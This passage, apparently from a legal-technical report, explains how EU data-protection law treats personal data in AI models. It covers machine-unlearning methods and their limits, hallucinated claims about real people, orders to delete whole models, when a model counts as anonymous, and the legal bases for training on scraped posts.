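This is stricter than differential privacy, which limits her message's influence but doesn't remove it.

Retraining a large model for every request would be very expensive. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training reduces the work by dividing the data in advance. For example, a developer might split the training set into 20 equal shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers by vote. If a patient's message is in only one shard, deleting it means retraining at most one of the 20 models.

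The developer can save more work by dividing each shard into slices, adding them to the training data one at a time, and storing a copy of the weights before adding each one. If her message is in slice 31 of 50, retraining can start from the copy stored just before slice 31 was added.

The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If k people's records are scattered at random, the average number of shards that need retraining is

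20 × (1 − (19/20)^k)

The table sets this figure beside the results that Bourtoule and colleagues reported with 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Dataset | Deletion requests | Shards affected, on average | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
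| ImageNet (photographs of objects) | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

Sharding stops helping at about three requests per shard. With 60 requests, an average of 19 of the 20 shards need retraining. A developer who knows which people are most likely to ask for deletion can put their data in a few shards, so that most requests affect only those shards.

Accuracy on ImageNet fell so much because the task is hard and each model saw only a twentieth of the photographs. Starting from a pre-trained model reduced the drop to about 2 percentage points, but sharding then doesn't make it easier to remove a person's data if it was used in pre-training.

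Developers also have to choose this method before training, so they can't apply it to an existing language model. It is more realistic for fine-tuning. A company that serves 20 clinics could train a small add-on on each clinic's messages. When a patient asks for deletion, it would retrain only the add-on for that patient's clinic.

Retraining can create new privacy problems. Earlier experiments with GPT-2 found that removing some people's email addresses can make it possible to extract other people's. Grasshoff and colleagues describe studies in which attackers queried a model before and after a deletion and used the differences between its answers to reconstruct the deleted data.

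### Changing the weights instead

Most research on language models looks for something cheaper than retraining. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs a training step backwards on the text to be forgotten:

new weight = old weight + (step size × gradient)

Gradient ascent raises the loss on "I have stopped taking my sertraline" and so makes the last word less likely, but it has no natural stopping point. A model that had never trained on the message might still give "sertraline" a 2 per cent chance, because many people take it. Gradient ascent keeps pushing that chance towards zero, and this can damage the model's ordinary English, which depends on the same weights. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that gradient ascent on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model achieved near-complete forgetting but severely damaged the model's general usefulness. Developers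 therefore usually alternate gradient ascent with ordinary training on text they want the model to keep.

Preference-based forgetting treats the unwanted text as a bad answer and pushes less hard as the model becomes less likely to give it. In the best-known version, negative preference optimisation, let r be the text's current probability divided by its original probability. At the simplest setting, the method multiplies each backward step by

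2r / (1 + r)

At the start, r is 1, so the step has its full size. Once the text is a hundredth as likely as it was at the start, the step is about 2 per cent of its full size.

Some methods search for the weights or layers that matter most for a particular fact, such as the link between Anna Berg and her phone number, and change only those. This does less damage elsewhere in the network if the search is accurate, but other layers may still hold enough of the fact for the model to reproduce it.

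*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) compares gradient ascent and preference-based forgetting on a small Llama model, each combined with training on text the model should retain. Gradient ascent lowered the memorisation score from 5.80 to about 4.2, and the preference-based method lowered it to about 2.1. Both cut the usefulness score from 2.90 to 2.10. Oddly, the results are almost identical on three datasets, so they are weak evidence for the size of the difference between the methods.

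### Testing whether a model has forgotten

To judge any of these methods, a tester ideally needs a second model that never trained on the deleted data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes this practical by using 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. The tester fine-tunes one model on all 4,000 pairs and another on the same set without the pairs for 2, 10 or 20 authors. The tester then uses an unlearning method to remove those authors from the full model, and checks how closely the resulting model resembles the one that never trained on them.

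None of the methods Maini and colleagues tried worked well. Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a score of 0.99 out of 1 for forgetting two authors. When the tests removed 10 or 20 authors, models treated with the older methods mostly answered questions about them with nonsense. This would protect a real person poorly, because an assistant that talks nonsense about only one patient reveals that someone tried to remove her data.

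TOFU is also easier than most real requests. The tester knows exactly which 40 pairs describe two authors, and no other document mentions them. A real person may appear in thousands of pages, under several spellings, alongside relatives who haven't made a request.

MUSE, which Weijia Shi and colleagues published in 2024, uses news articles and the Harry Potter books to test separately whether a model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the contents. An unlearning method can prevent one without preventing the other. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports how much a model still remembers after unlearning with the paper's own method, both before and after compression, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

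| Text to forget | Test | Before compression | After compression to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Word-for-word continuation | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| News | Questions about the contents | 19.4 | 28.8 |
| Books | Word-for-word continuation | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Books | Questions about the contents | 30.9 | 25.5 |

The model no longer recited the texts but still answered some questions about them correctly. A model never trained on them would also guess some answers right, so scores on these questions shouldn't be expected to fall to zero.

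### Forgotten text that comes back

These are good results for a compressed model, and many older methods do far worse. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to remove knowledge while keeping the model useful. On average, the models still retained 21 per cent of that knowledge, and compressing them to 4 bits per weight raised this to 83 per cent.

Compression rounds a model's weights to make it small enough for cheaper hardware, such as a phone. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values, for example from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.54 to 0.51, both numbers round to 0.5, so compression erases the change. With 8 bits, there are 256 values, close enough together to preserve the difference. According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, 4-bit compression can undo unlearning because methods that avoid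 damaging the model make changes small enough for rounding to erase.

Developers can partly solve this by updating only the layers most important for forgetting. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report that much more of the forgetting survives compression with this method on both the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks.

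Further training can also bring deleted text back. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes attacks that recover supposedly forgotten knowledge by fine-tuning on a small amount of other data. One study it reviews concluded that existing methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tests 150 unlearned models, including with a relearning test that trains them for one more pass over the forgotten text itself.

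Any model can learn a text by training on it, so relearning shows that unlearning was incomplete only if the unlearned model learns the text faster than a model that never saw it. An attacker who already has the patient's message also gains little by teaching it to the model again. Attacks that use other data are more worrying, because a company could accidentally restore her message while fine-tuning the model on other patients' mail.

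Some newer unlearning methods guard against later training that would restore the removed text. They search for the small change to the model's weights that would best do so, then adjust the model so that even this change fails. This protects only against changes up to the chosen size, which an attacker can exceed by training for longer.

### Removing data and blocking outputs

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it, without changing the model. It might mask every private phone number, or block any answer that names Anna Berg. CNIL prefers general rules like the first to a list of people who have complained. A list blocks harmless answers about everyone else called Anna Berg, and a user who notices the gap may guess that she objected. The operator also has to keep her name to block it. If the operator releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without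 the filter.

Many researchers and companies now use "unlearning" for filters as well as for changes to a model's weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that this confuses removal, which takes the influence of chosen data out of the model, with suppression, which keeps unwanted content out of its answers. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

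Even if the company retrains its assistant without the patient's messages, the assistant may still infer her illness from details in a user's prompt. A filter may stop the assistant from ever mentioning her again, but her messages would still affect the assistant's weights.

The best remedy depends on the complaint. If a company used someone's messages without permission, retraining the model without them addresses that wrong, even if the model can still make guesses about the person. If someone is afraid that their manager will read about their illness, a reliable filter may help more. Bogen and colleagues doubt that any unlearning method will achieve full legal compliance, but accept that these methods can have limited benefits.

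One argument for accepting suppression is that European courts have done so before. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google had to remove certain links from search results for a person's name in its EU versions, but not worldwide. Bogen and colleagues note that the ruling didn't necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. But suppression is harder to verify in a chatbot than in a search engine. It is fairly easy to check whether a link still appears under someone's name, while nobody can try every prompt that might lead a chatbot to reveal a fact.

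Others defend differential privacy as a substitute for removal, because it limits each person's influence on the model from the start. That seems reasonable if the patient is worried about leakage and epsilon is small. It is less convincing if she wants the company to stop benefiting from messages it had no right to use. More practically, Grasshoff and colleagues consider approximate unlearning arguably the best feasible way to honour requests today, even though there is no standard way to verify it.

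### When the model invents the facts

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to Austria's data-protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Schrems told Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI had replied that it could only block certain prompts, not correct the date.

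In a later, more serious case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it gave the correct number and sex of his children and his home town (Euronews, 2025). On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data-protection authority that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy principle. The group wants OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to stop such errors.

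Unlearning is badly suited to this problem because the model produced the story by combining patterns from many texts, so there may be no false document to remove. Deleting true pages about Holmen could make matters worse, since a model that lacks a fact often generates a false one. Better remedies are to train the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, or to have it look up reliable sources. According to Heise, ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, which noyb attributes to web search, but that doesn't show that anyone has corrected the underlying model.

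OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reports that an EDPB task force found such measures help with transparency but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB also applies the accuracy principle to a model's output when developers expect that output to include personal data.

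A possible defence is that an invented statement isn't personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. On that test, the answer about Holmen would be hard to defend because it named him and mixed the false conviction with true details about his family.

Neither complaint has led to a published decision. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads both cases. noyb's record of the Schrems complaint, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the complaint reached the commission's complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and was still pending late that year. The Holmen complaint was pending in late November 2026, and noyb's last listed update is from June 2025.

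### Orders to delete a whole model

A regulator can order a company to destroy a model, which avoids the problem of finding one person's data in it. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has used it in several settlements.

In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, whose photo app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and had kept pictures from closed accounts. The company had to delete those pictures and any face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its system for spotting suspected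 shoplifters, along with models developed from them, and to tell other companies to delete their copies.

Orders to destroy a model remove the company's reward for misusing data, and they don't require proof of what the model memorised. They make most sense when the company obtained much of the training data improperly. Bogen and colleagues consider it an extreme reading of Article 17 to destroy a model trained on millions of people's text because one patient asked for her messages to be deleted.

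European authorities can also order a developer to erase a model. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB says each authority may choose which measure to impose, but the measure must be proportionate to the case.

### What regulators accept as erasure

Scholars disagree about whether one person can demand full retraining. Grasshoff and colleagues quote Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that Article 17 supports such a demand because only full retraining is proven to guarantee erasure. CNIL weighs the harm to the person against the cost to the developer. If a public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase her data, the developer may in principle refuse because retraining would cost so much. But if an insurance company's model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim, the developer must in principle offer a solution.

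CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy and lets developers handle many requests together by retraining periodically. A filter can protect people until the next retraining. Where retraining would be disproportionate, a filter may be enough on its own, provided the developer shows that it works and that users can't bypass it. A developer that refuses a request today may have to grant it later if the technology improves.

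The EDPB's draft guidelines are stricter about special category data that a scraper collects by accident. Developers must delete such data from their datasets as soon as they find it and block it from the model's answers. The EDPB says that unlearning may replace filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion. Current approximate methods cannot guarantee this, so a company that has only run gradient ascent on the patient's messages would be unwise to tell her that it has erased them.

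Even when a developer retrains a model properly, it can replace only the copies it can reach. Other companies may have fine-tuned the old version and passed it on, creating hidden derivatives that Grasshoff and colleagues call "models in the dark". CNIL recommends contracts that require customers to use an updated version. People can't ask a company they have never heard of to correct or remove their data, and a developer that has published its weights for anyone to download may not know who has them.

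## When does the law treat a dataset or a model as anonymous?

The rights to see, correct and erase data cover only personal data. If nobody can identify anyone from a dataset or a model, the GDPR does not apply to it. Its owner can then keep, sell or publish it without a legal basis and without telling the people whose data was used. If a company's assistant counted as anonymous, the company could refuse the patient's request for erasure and would not have to retrain the model.

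However, making data anonymous is itself processing. The company would still have needed a legal basis to collect the patient's messages and train on them, as well as an exception to the ban on using health data.

### Who counts as identifiable

The GDPR's test takes account of all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. The most detailed official reading is in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 30 October 2026. In the EDPB's reading, identifying a person means distinguishing her from others so that it becomes possible to treat her differently, even without knowing her name. For example, an advertising company that knows a woman only by a code derived from her phone's settings has identified her if it uses the code to choose her adverts.

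The chance of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted three reasons for disregarding a method: it is impossible, it takes disproportionate time, money and labour, or the law forbids it. The EDPB interprets these cautiously:

- A contract that bans re-identification is not a legal prohibition, though it can support technical measures.
- A company that lacks the skill to re-identify people may still be able to hire someone who has it.
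- A lack of motive is a poor defence, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.
- A legal ban may not be enough if there is evidence that people break it, for instance because hackers have attacked similar systems.

Cost is also becoming a weaker barrier to re-identification. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, and Lermen and colleagues' software has already searched for people's names at one to four dollars per person.

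In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, proposed three criteria for anonymous data: nobody can single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about a person. The draft guidelines update these as No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meet all three are safely anonymous, but data that fail any of them need further analysis.

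The clinic's 3-anonymous table, which listed each patient's age band, partial postcode and condition, shows how the criteria differ. Only one row combines the fifties age band with asthma, so that record is isolated. The three patients in their thirties have identical rows, so none is isolated, but a neighbour who knows that one of them is in the table can still infer that she has depression. Whether the table is anonymous also depends on who could realistically get it and would know that she is in it. There may be no such person at a well-guarded research institute whose staff never met the patients, but once the clinic publishes the table, her neighbours can read it.

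An inference counts against the anonymity of a dataset or model only if it is about a particular person and depends on that person's data having been included. A bank might learn from anonymous loan records that people with certain attributes often default, then use this to predict whether a new customer will. The prediction is personal data about the customer, but the loan records remain anonymous. By the same reasoning, a model's ability to guess a stranger's home town from her posts does not make the model personal data.

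The EDPB suggests separating the two kinds of inference by comparing results from the original data with results from a version that leaves out everything about the person. If the inference works equally well both times, it did not come from that person's data. This is close to the comparison that defines differential privacy, but the EDPB's comparison checks one inference at a time, while differential privacy limits every possible inference in advance.

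### The EDPB's test for models

In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Some models clearly are not, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For models that nobody designed to reveal personal data, authorities must decide case by case. Two things must both be insignificantly likely, for every person in the training data:

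1. Someone extracts that person's data directly from the model, for instance by analysing its weights.
2. Someone obtains the data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

The EDPB lists evidence that an authority may consider:

- **Design:** how the developer chose its sources, whether it filtered or pseudonymised the data, what it did to reduce overfitting, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy.
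- **Analysis:** code reviews and audits that check whether engineers built the safeguards as planned.
- **Attack tests:** attempts at membership and attribute inference, extraction and reconstruction of training data.
- **Documents:** risk assessments, advice from the data protection officer, the ratio of training data to parameters, and records of who tested the model, when and how.

Passing a test does not prove that a model is anonymous, because it shows resistance only to the attacks tried. A data-protection authority may demand less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one open to the public. If the developer's evidence does not show that its measures worked, the authority can find a breach of the accountability principle.

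### Hamburg's objection

Hamburg's data-protection authority had taken a very different view in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that large language models store no personal data. By its reasoning, the models contain fragments of words and numerical relationships between them, and no fragment contains information about a person. It added that a correct personal detail in an answer might be a coincidence, and that attacks that extract training data might take disproportionate effort.

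On this view, storing a language model on a server is not processing personal data. The patient could exercise her rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. Training on her messages would still have to comply with the GDPR.

The argument about fragments would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data, because a computer stores the name "Anna Berg" as nine numbers, one per character, and none of them describes a person. The relevant question is whether someone can recover the name. The EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. GPT-2 reproduced one person's contact details and Llama 3.1 70B reproduced whole books, which chance cannot explain.

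Hamburg is right that a model cannot contain most of its training text. VaultGemma's billion weights take up about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while its 13 trillion training tokens would fill roughly 50,000 gigabytes. But a phone number takes up only a few bytes, so a model has room to store some, and comparing the sizes doesn't show whose numbers it kept.

The points about coincidence and effort are stronger. Luo and colleagues found that models often guessed email addresses from hints in the prompt, and the most exposed passage in Hayes and colleagues' tests would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract. Such results might help to show that a particular model is anonymous, but they cannot support a rule for all language models, because other models leak far more readily. The EDPB's case-by-case approach therefore fits the evidence better.

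### Anonymous to whom?

Whether data counts as anonymous can also depend on who holds it. The leading case, the CJEU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025), arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation, and invited their comments. Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* explains that the SRB pseudonymised the comments and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the key linking them to their authors. Some authors complained, and the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the SRB should have told them about sharing the comments with Deloitte. A lower EU court partly annulled that finding in 2023.

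The Court of Justice overturned the annulment on 4 September 2025. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) sets out three main rulings:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Pseudonymised data are not always personal data for a recipient.
- The duty to inform people applies when the controller collects their data.

The second ruling helps recipients that cannot reasonably identify anyone, but the third limits how much it helps the sender. The comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them, so it had to tell the commenters who would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

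The draft guidelines apply the ruling to data sharing in general. If a hospital sends coded records to an independent research institute, the EDPB judges whether they are personal data from the institute's point of view. If an agency analyses customer records on a shop's behalf, the EDPB uses the shop's point of view for both. So if the clinic hired a software company to train a model under the clinic's instructions, the coded messages would be personal data for the company too, even if it could not identify any patient. If the company trained its own product, it could try to show that the messages were anonymous in its hands. That would be difficult, because replacing a patient's name leaves her pregnancy, her medication and her mother's illness in the text.

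If a company is reasonably likely to send data to someone who may be able to identify people in it, the EDPB considers the data personal for both of them, even if the company cannot identify anyone itself. A developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to everyone, so arguing that it cannot identify anyone itself would be a weak defence.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would rewrite the definition of personal data so that information does not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. The member states' compromise text dropped the new definition, according to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Their negotiating position would instead deal with pseudonymised data in a new Article 25a. Its number would place it among the duties of controllers. The European Parliament still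 has to agree to any change.

### A million Italian patients

The health-data company IQVIA tested the limits of these arguments in Italy. Its database held records of about one million patients of 800 family doctors, and pharmaceutical companies commissioned studies based on it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*, IQVIA paid for an add-on that copied records from the doctors' software, and the doctors received their software subscriptions free in return.

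On 23 September 2026 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined IQVIA €7 million and rejected its claim that patient data were anonymous because a meaningless code replaced each patient's name. According to the EDPB's summary, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, each patient kept the same code over time. Combined with year of birth, sex, location, diagnoses and prescriptions, the code made it possible to single out patients and potentially re-identify them by reasonable means.

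A lasting code makes patients easier to single out because it links their records. Suppose a million patients are spread evenly over 90 birth years, two sexes and 100 provinces. Each combination then describes about 56 people. Suppose also that each person had one vaccination and one course of antibiotics last year, in random months, which gives 144 possible pairs of months. A patient's colleague who remembers both months will often find only one matching record. Without the code, the colleague could not tell that the vaccination and the antibiotics belonged to the same patient.

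IQVIA had commissioned two assessments that rated the risk of re-identification as low, one of them based on k-anonymity. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the Garante was unconvinced, because k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes and can leave people exposed. Along with IQVIA's ownership of the database and its choice of the add-on, the assessments also helped to show that it was the controller from the moment the data left the doctor's practice. It therefore could not rely on the SRB ruling as if it were only a recipient in someone else's project.

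Some of the data was clearly not anonymous, because doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses into free-text fields and the add-on did not remove them. According to the EDPB's summary, the database directly identified about 3,370 patients and included health data for about 3,080 of them. Anyone who trains a model on clinical notes faces the same problem.

The Garante gave IQVIA 120 days either to comply with the GDPR, if it wants to continue, or to let the doctors anonymise the records independently. IQVIA can still appeal. According to Hennis, the decision treats any dataset that fails one of the three old criteria as personal data, which is stricter than the EDPB's draft. The draft's less strict test would hardly have helped IQVIA, since the Garante found that people were identifiable in practice.

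In France, IQVIA had already made the SRB argument unsuccessfully. The CNIL's *Health data* (2026) reports a €5 million fine in May against the group's French company, which ran two databases covering tens of millions of people. The CNIL fined it mainly for breaking the conditions of its authorisations. It also found that the data were at most pseudonymised, because they included a unique code and very detailed records, and noted that before the SRB ruling IQVIA had never denied processing personal data.

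### How small is "insignificant"?

Both decisions concerned tables in which the risk was fairly obvious. A model trained with differential privacy is a harder case, because its developer can quantify the risk but has no legal threshold to compare it with. Neither the EDPB's opinion nor its draft guidelines set one, and no data-protection authority appears to have named an epsilon or an extraction rate that counts as insignificant.

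VaultGemma, Google's language model with an epsilon of 2 per training sequence, would be a good test case. Anyone can download its weights, so an authority should expect strong evidence that it is anonymous. Google tested about a million training passages for memorisation and found no copied text. If Google chose the passages at random, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, about 38,000 of the roughly 12.7 billion sequences VaultGemma trained on could contain a passage it would reproduce. The test also looked for 50-token passages, so it could miss a phone number, which is much shorter. Since the EDPB's conditions apply to every person, a test that finds no copied text cannot satisfy them on its own.

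The mathematical guarantee covers every sequence, including the ones nobody tested. Suppose a ten-digit phone number is so random that a model that never saw it has a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing it at each attempt. If the number appears in k training sequences, the guarantee limits the chance to

chance with the number ≤ e^(2k) × chance without it + delta for k sequences

| Sequences containing the number | Highest possible chance in one attempt | Highest possible chance in a million attempts |
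|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 1.2 billion | 0.07% |
| 3 | About 1 in 21 million | 4% |
| 7 | About 1 in 7,000 | No useful limit |
| 12 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

If a phone number appears once, even a million attempts to extract it would probably fail, and the attacker could not easily tell the right number from the wrong ones. An authority could reasonably call that risk insignificant. But someone who puts their phone number under every forum post may appear in hundreds of sequences, and the guarantee then proves nothing about their risk. The risk may still be tiny, but Google would have to show that with attack tests.

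With an epsilon of 2, membership inference can raise a 50 per cent suspicion that a sequence was in the training data to as much as 88 per cent. This hardly matters for a public web page. But if an addiction clinic fine-tuned a model with the same epsilon per patient, an employer who became 88 per cent sure that someone was a patient might treat them differently. The same epsilon could therefore be acceptable for one model and too high for another, which is a good reason for regulators not to set a single limit.

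Public figures are probably the biggest obstacle to treating VaultGemma as anonymous. If the model correctly states where a living politician was born, its answer relates to someone in its training data, so it fails the second condition of the EDPB's opinion as written. The draft guidelines might allow an exception, because they disregard inferences that anyone could draw from general knowledge. But if Google had removed every page about the politician, the model could not have learned the answer, so the EDPB's comparison ties the answer to the politician's data. On a strict reading, VaultGemma is not anonymous, even though its protection for a person mentioned only once is stronger than any leak test could show.

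## When does EU law allow personal data to be used to train AI?

A developer needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases to train a model on personal data, even if the finished model is anonymous. Three of them cover legal duties, life-threatening emergencies and official tasks, which seldom apply to a company building a chatbot. A contract is a valid basis only if the company needs the data to deliver what the person ordered. That leaves consent and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets a company use personal data without asking for consent if the use is necessary and people's rights do not override the company's interest.

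Developers rarely rely on consent. A company that has scraped the patient's forum post knows her only by a username, so it usually can't ask her. Even if she consented, she could withdraw her consent at any time, including after training, when removing her data from the model is expensive or impossible. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB says that private companies often rely on legitimate interest when they scrape data for generative AI. The GDPR does not rank its six legal bases, so legitimate interest is as valid as consent. But the company must carry out a three-step assessment before it starts, and keep a record of it.

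### Forum posts and a chatbot

Suppose a company wants to train a general chatbot on ten years of public posts from two forums, one about programming and one about health, where the patient asked about her antidepressant. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models sets out how data-protection authorities should judge such a plan.

**Interest.** The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The opinion accepts building a conversational agent to assist users as an example, so the company passes this step if it is building one. It would fail if it were collecting posts for products it might think of later, because that interest is speculative, or if the product were illegal, such as one that the EU's AI Act bans for manipulating people.

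The company then has to show that using the posts is **necessary**, meaning that they will help and that no less intrusive method would do. It fails this test if it could build the chatbot without personal data. It might argue that encyclopaedias and synthetic dialogues don't teach a model how people describe a software fault or a side effect in their own words, but that wouldn't justify keeping usernames and email addresses.

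The opinion refers to alternatives that achieve the purpose "just as effectively", but a footnote quotes a stricter view. In a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign residents, Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the EU's Court of Justice, thought an alternative need only "perform adequately". If a chatbot trained without the forums would be slightly worse at informal questions, the posts are necessary under the first standard but perhaps not under the second. Which standard applies could decide many cases, since removing a group of websites often changes a model's average test scores very little.

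A company that already deals with the people whose data it uses can find it harder to show that the use is necessary. In October 2024 the EU Court of Justice pointed out that a Dutch tennis association could have asked its members before selling their details to sponsors. A company that runs a health forum could likewise ask its users before training AI on their posts, but an outside scraper usually could not.

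**Balance.** Finally, the company weighs its interest against the interests of the people whose posts it wants to use. Authorities look at how sensitive the data are, how many people they concern, whether those people include children, and what could happen to the people affected. The EDPB also counts effects on people whose data never leak. For example, people may start to censor themselves if they believe companies copy everything they write in public. Authorities also consider benefits, including any the patient would get from using the chatbot.

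Whether training is lawful depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect when they wrote the text. The EDPB considers whether the post was public, what kind of site it was on, what privacy settings the site offered, and whether the writer knows that the information is online. Mentioning AI in a privacy policy does not by itself establish that people could expect this use. In a 2023 judgment about Meta, the Court doubted that "product improvement" could justify processing data on Meta's scale when users could not reasonably expect it, especially if they were children.

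The company therefore has a much stronger case for training on posts from the programming forum than on those from the health forum. Programming forum users mostly discuss code, and many post in the hope that strangers will reuse their answers. On the health forum, people describe their illnesses to others who have them, and someone who did so in 2016 could hardly have foreseen that their post would be used to train a chatbot.

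If the balance goes against the company, it can try to shift it with mitigating measures. The opinion suggests these among others:

- leave a reasonable time between collecting the posts and training on them, so that people can object;
- let anyone opt out beforehand without giving a reason;
- delete posts on request even when the right to erasure doesn't strictly apply;
- minimise the data further, for instance by inventing replacement names or skipping especially intrusive sites.

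A measure counts in the company's favour only if the law doesn't already require it, so removing email addresses doesn't count if data minimisation obliges the company to remove them. The company would be wise to leave the health forum out of the training data, publish its assessment, and announce on the programming forum that it will start training in, say, three months. An authority could still disagree, because the opinion doesn't specify how many measures are enough.

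The company would also have to tell people what it is doing. According to the draft guidelines, it may not have to notify people individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The opinion strictly limits this exception to cases that meet all its conditions, so the company can't assume it applies just because it has scraped a lot of posts.

### Health data that nobody meant to collect

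Even if a developer excludes health forums, the training set will still contain health data, because people also mention their illnesses when they discuss programming. The GDPR bans processing such special category data, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. In its 2023 judgment on Meta, the EU Court of Justice added that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the ban. Read literally, that would make almost any large web crawl illegal.

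One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". It may apply to a patient's account of her own medication if she meant the general public to read it. It does not apply to her remark that her mother had the same illness, because her mother did not make that information public.

Developers therefore look to the Court's 2019 decision in *GC and Others*. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the search results for their names. The linked pages included reports of one man's ties to the Church of Scientology and another's conviction for sexual offences against minors. The Court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google had to examine a link when the person concerned asked it to, but did not have to check every page on the web in advance.

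The EDPB says in its draft guidelines that this reasoning can be relevant to AI training if the developer collected the sensitive data incidentally, the data are only a residual part of the dataset, and the developer took measures to prevent their collection and dissemination. The developer must also assess whether the ruling fits its own case.

The comparison between AI developers and search engines holds only in part. Neither can check billions of pages before collecting them. But when someone complains, Google can remove a link without affecting the rest of its index. A developer can delete the text from its dataset, but can't easily remove the text's influence from a model already trained on it. If the Court excused search engines from checking in advance because they can act afterwards, developers have a weaker claim to the same treatment.

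### Meta's victory in Cologne

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in Germany, has applied this reasoning to Meta. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, starting on 27 May. It had dropped a similar plan in 2024 after the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator, intervened. The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the court for an urgent order to stop the training.

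On 23 May 2025 the court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing its AI and that no equally effective alternative was available. In balancing the interests, it gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public and that search engines could find many of them. It also counted in Meta's favour that the company removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, had told its users about the plan, and let them object or make their posts private. On sensitive data, the court followed *GC and Others* and held that the ban protects third parties mentioned in a post only once they ask Meta to remove the data.

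That last point is more generous to developers than the EDPB's later draft, under which they should also take measures beforehand. The judgment also has limited authority because the court had only a few days, made a summary assessment in interim proceedings, and referred no questions to the Court of Justice. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application by the Dutch foundation SOMI as not urgent, without deciding whether the training was lawful.

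An independent scraper would also find it hard to benefit from the Cologne ruling. The court ruled for Meta partly because Meta could show every user a notice and offer each of them a form. A company that scrapes someone else's forum has no such channel to the forum's users.

### How the right to object works

When a company relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a conditional right to object. They have to give grounds relating to their particular situation. A patient, for example, could cite her pregnancy or the risk that her employer will recognise her. The company must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. The EDPB counts an unconditional opt-out as a mitigating measure because it goes further than Article 21 by requiring no grounds.

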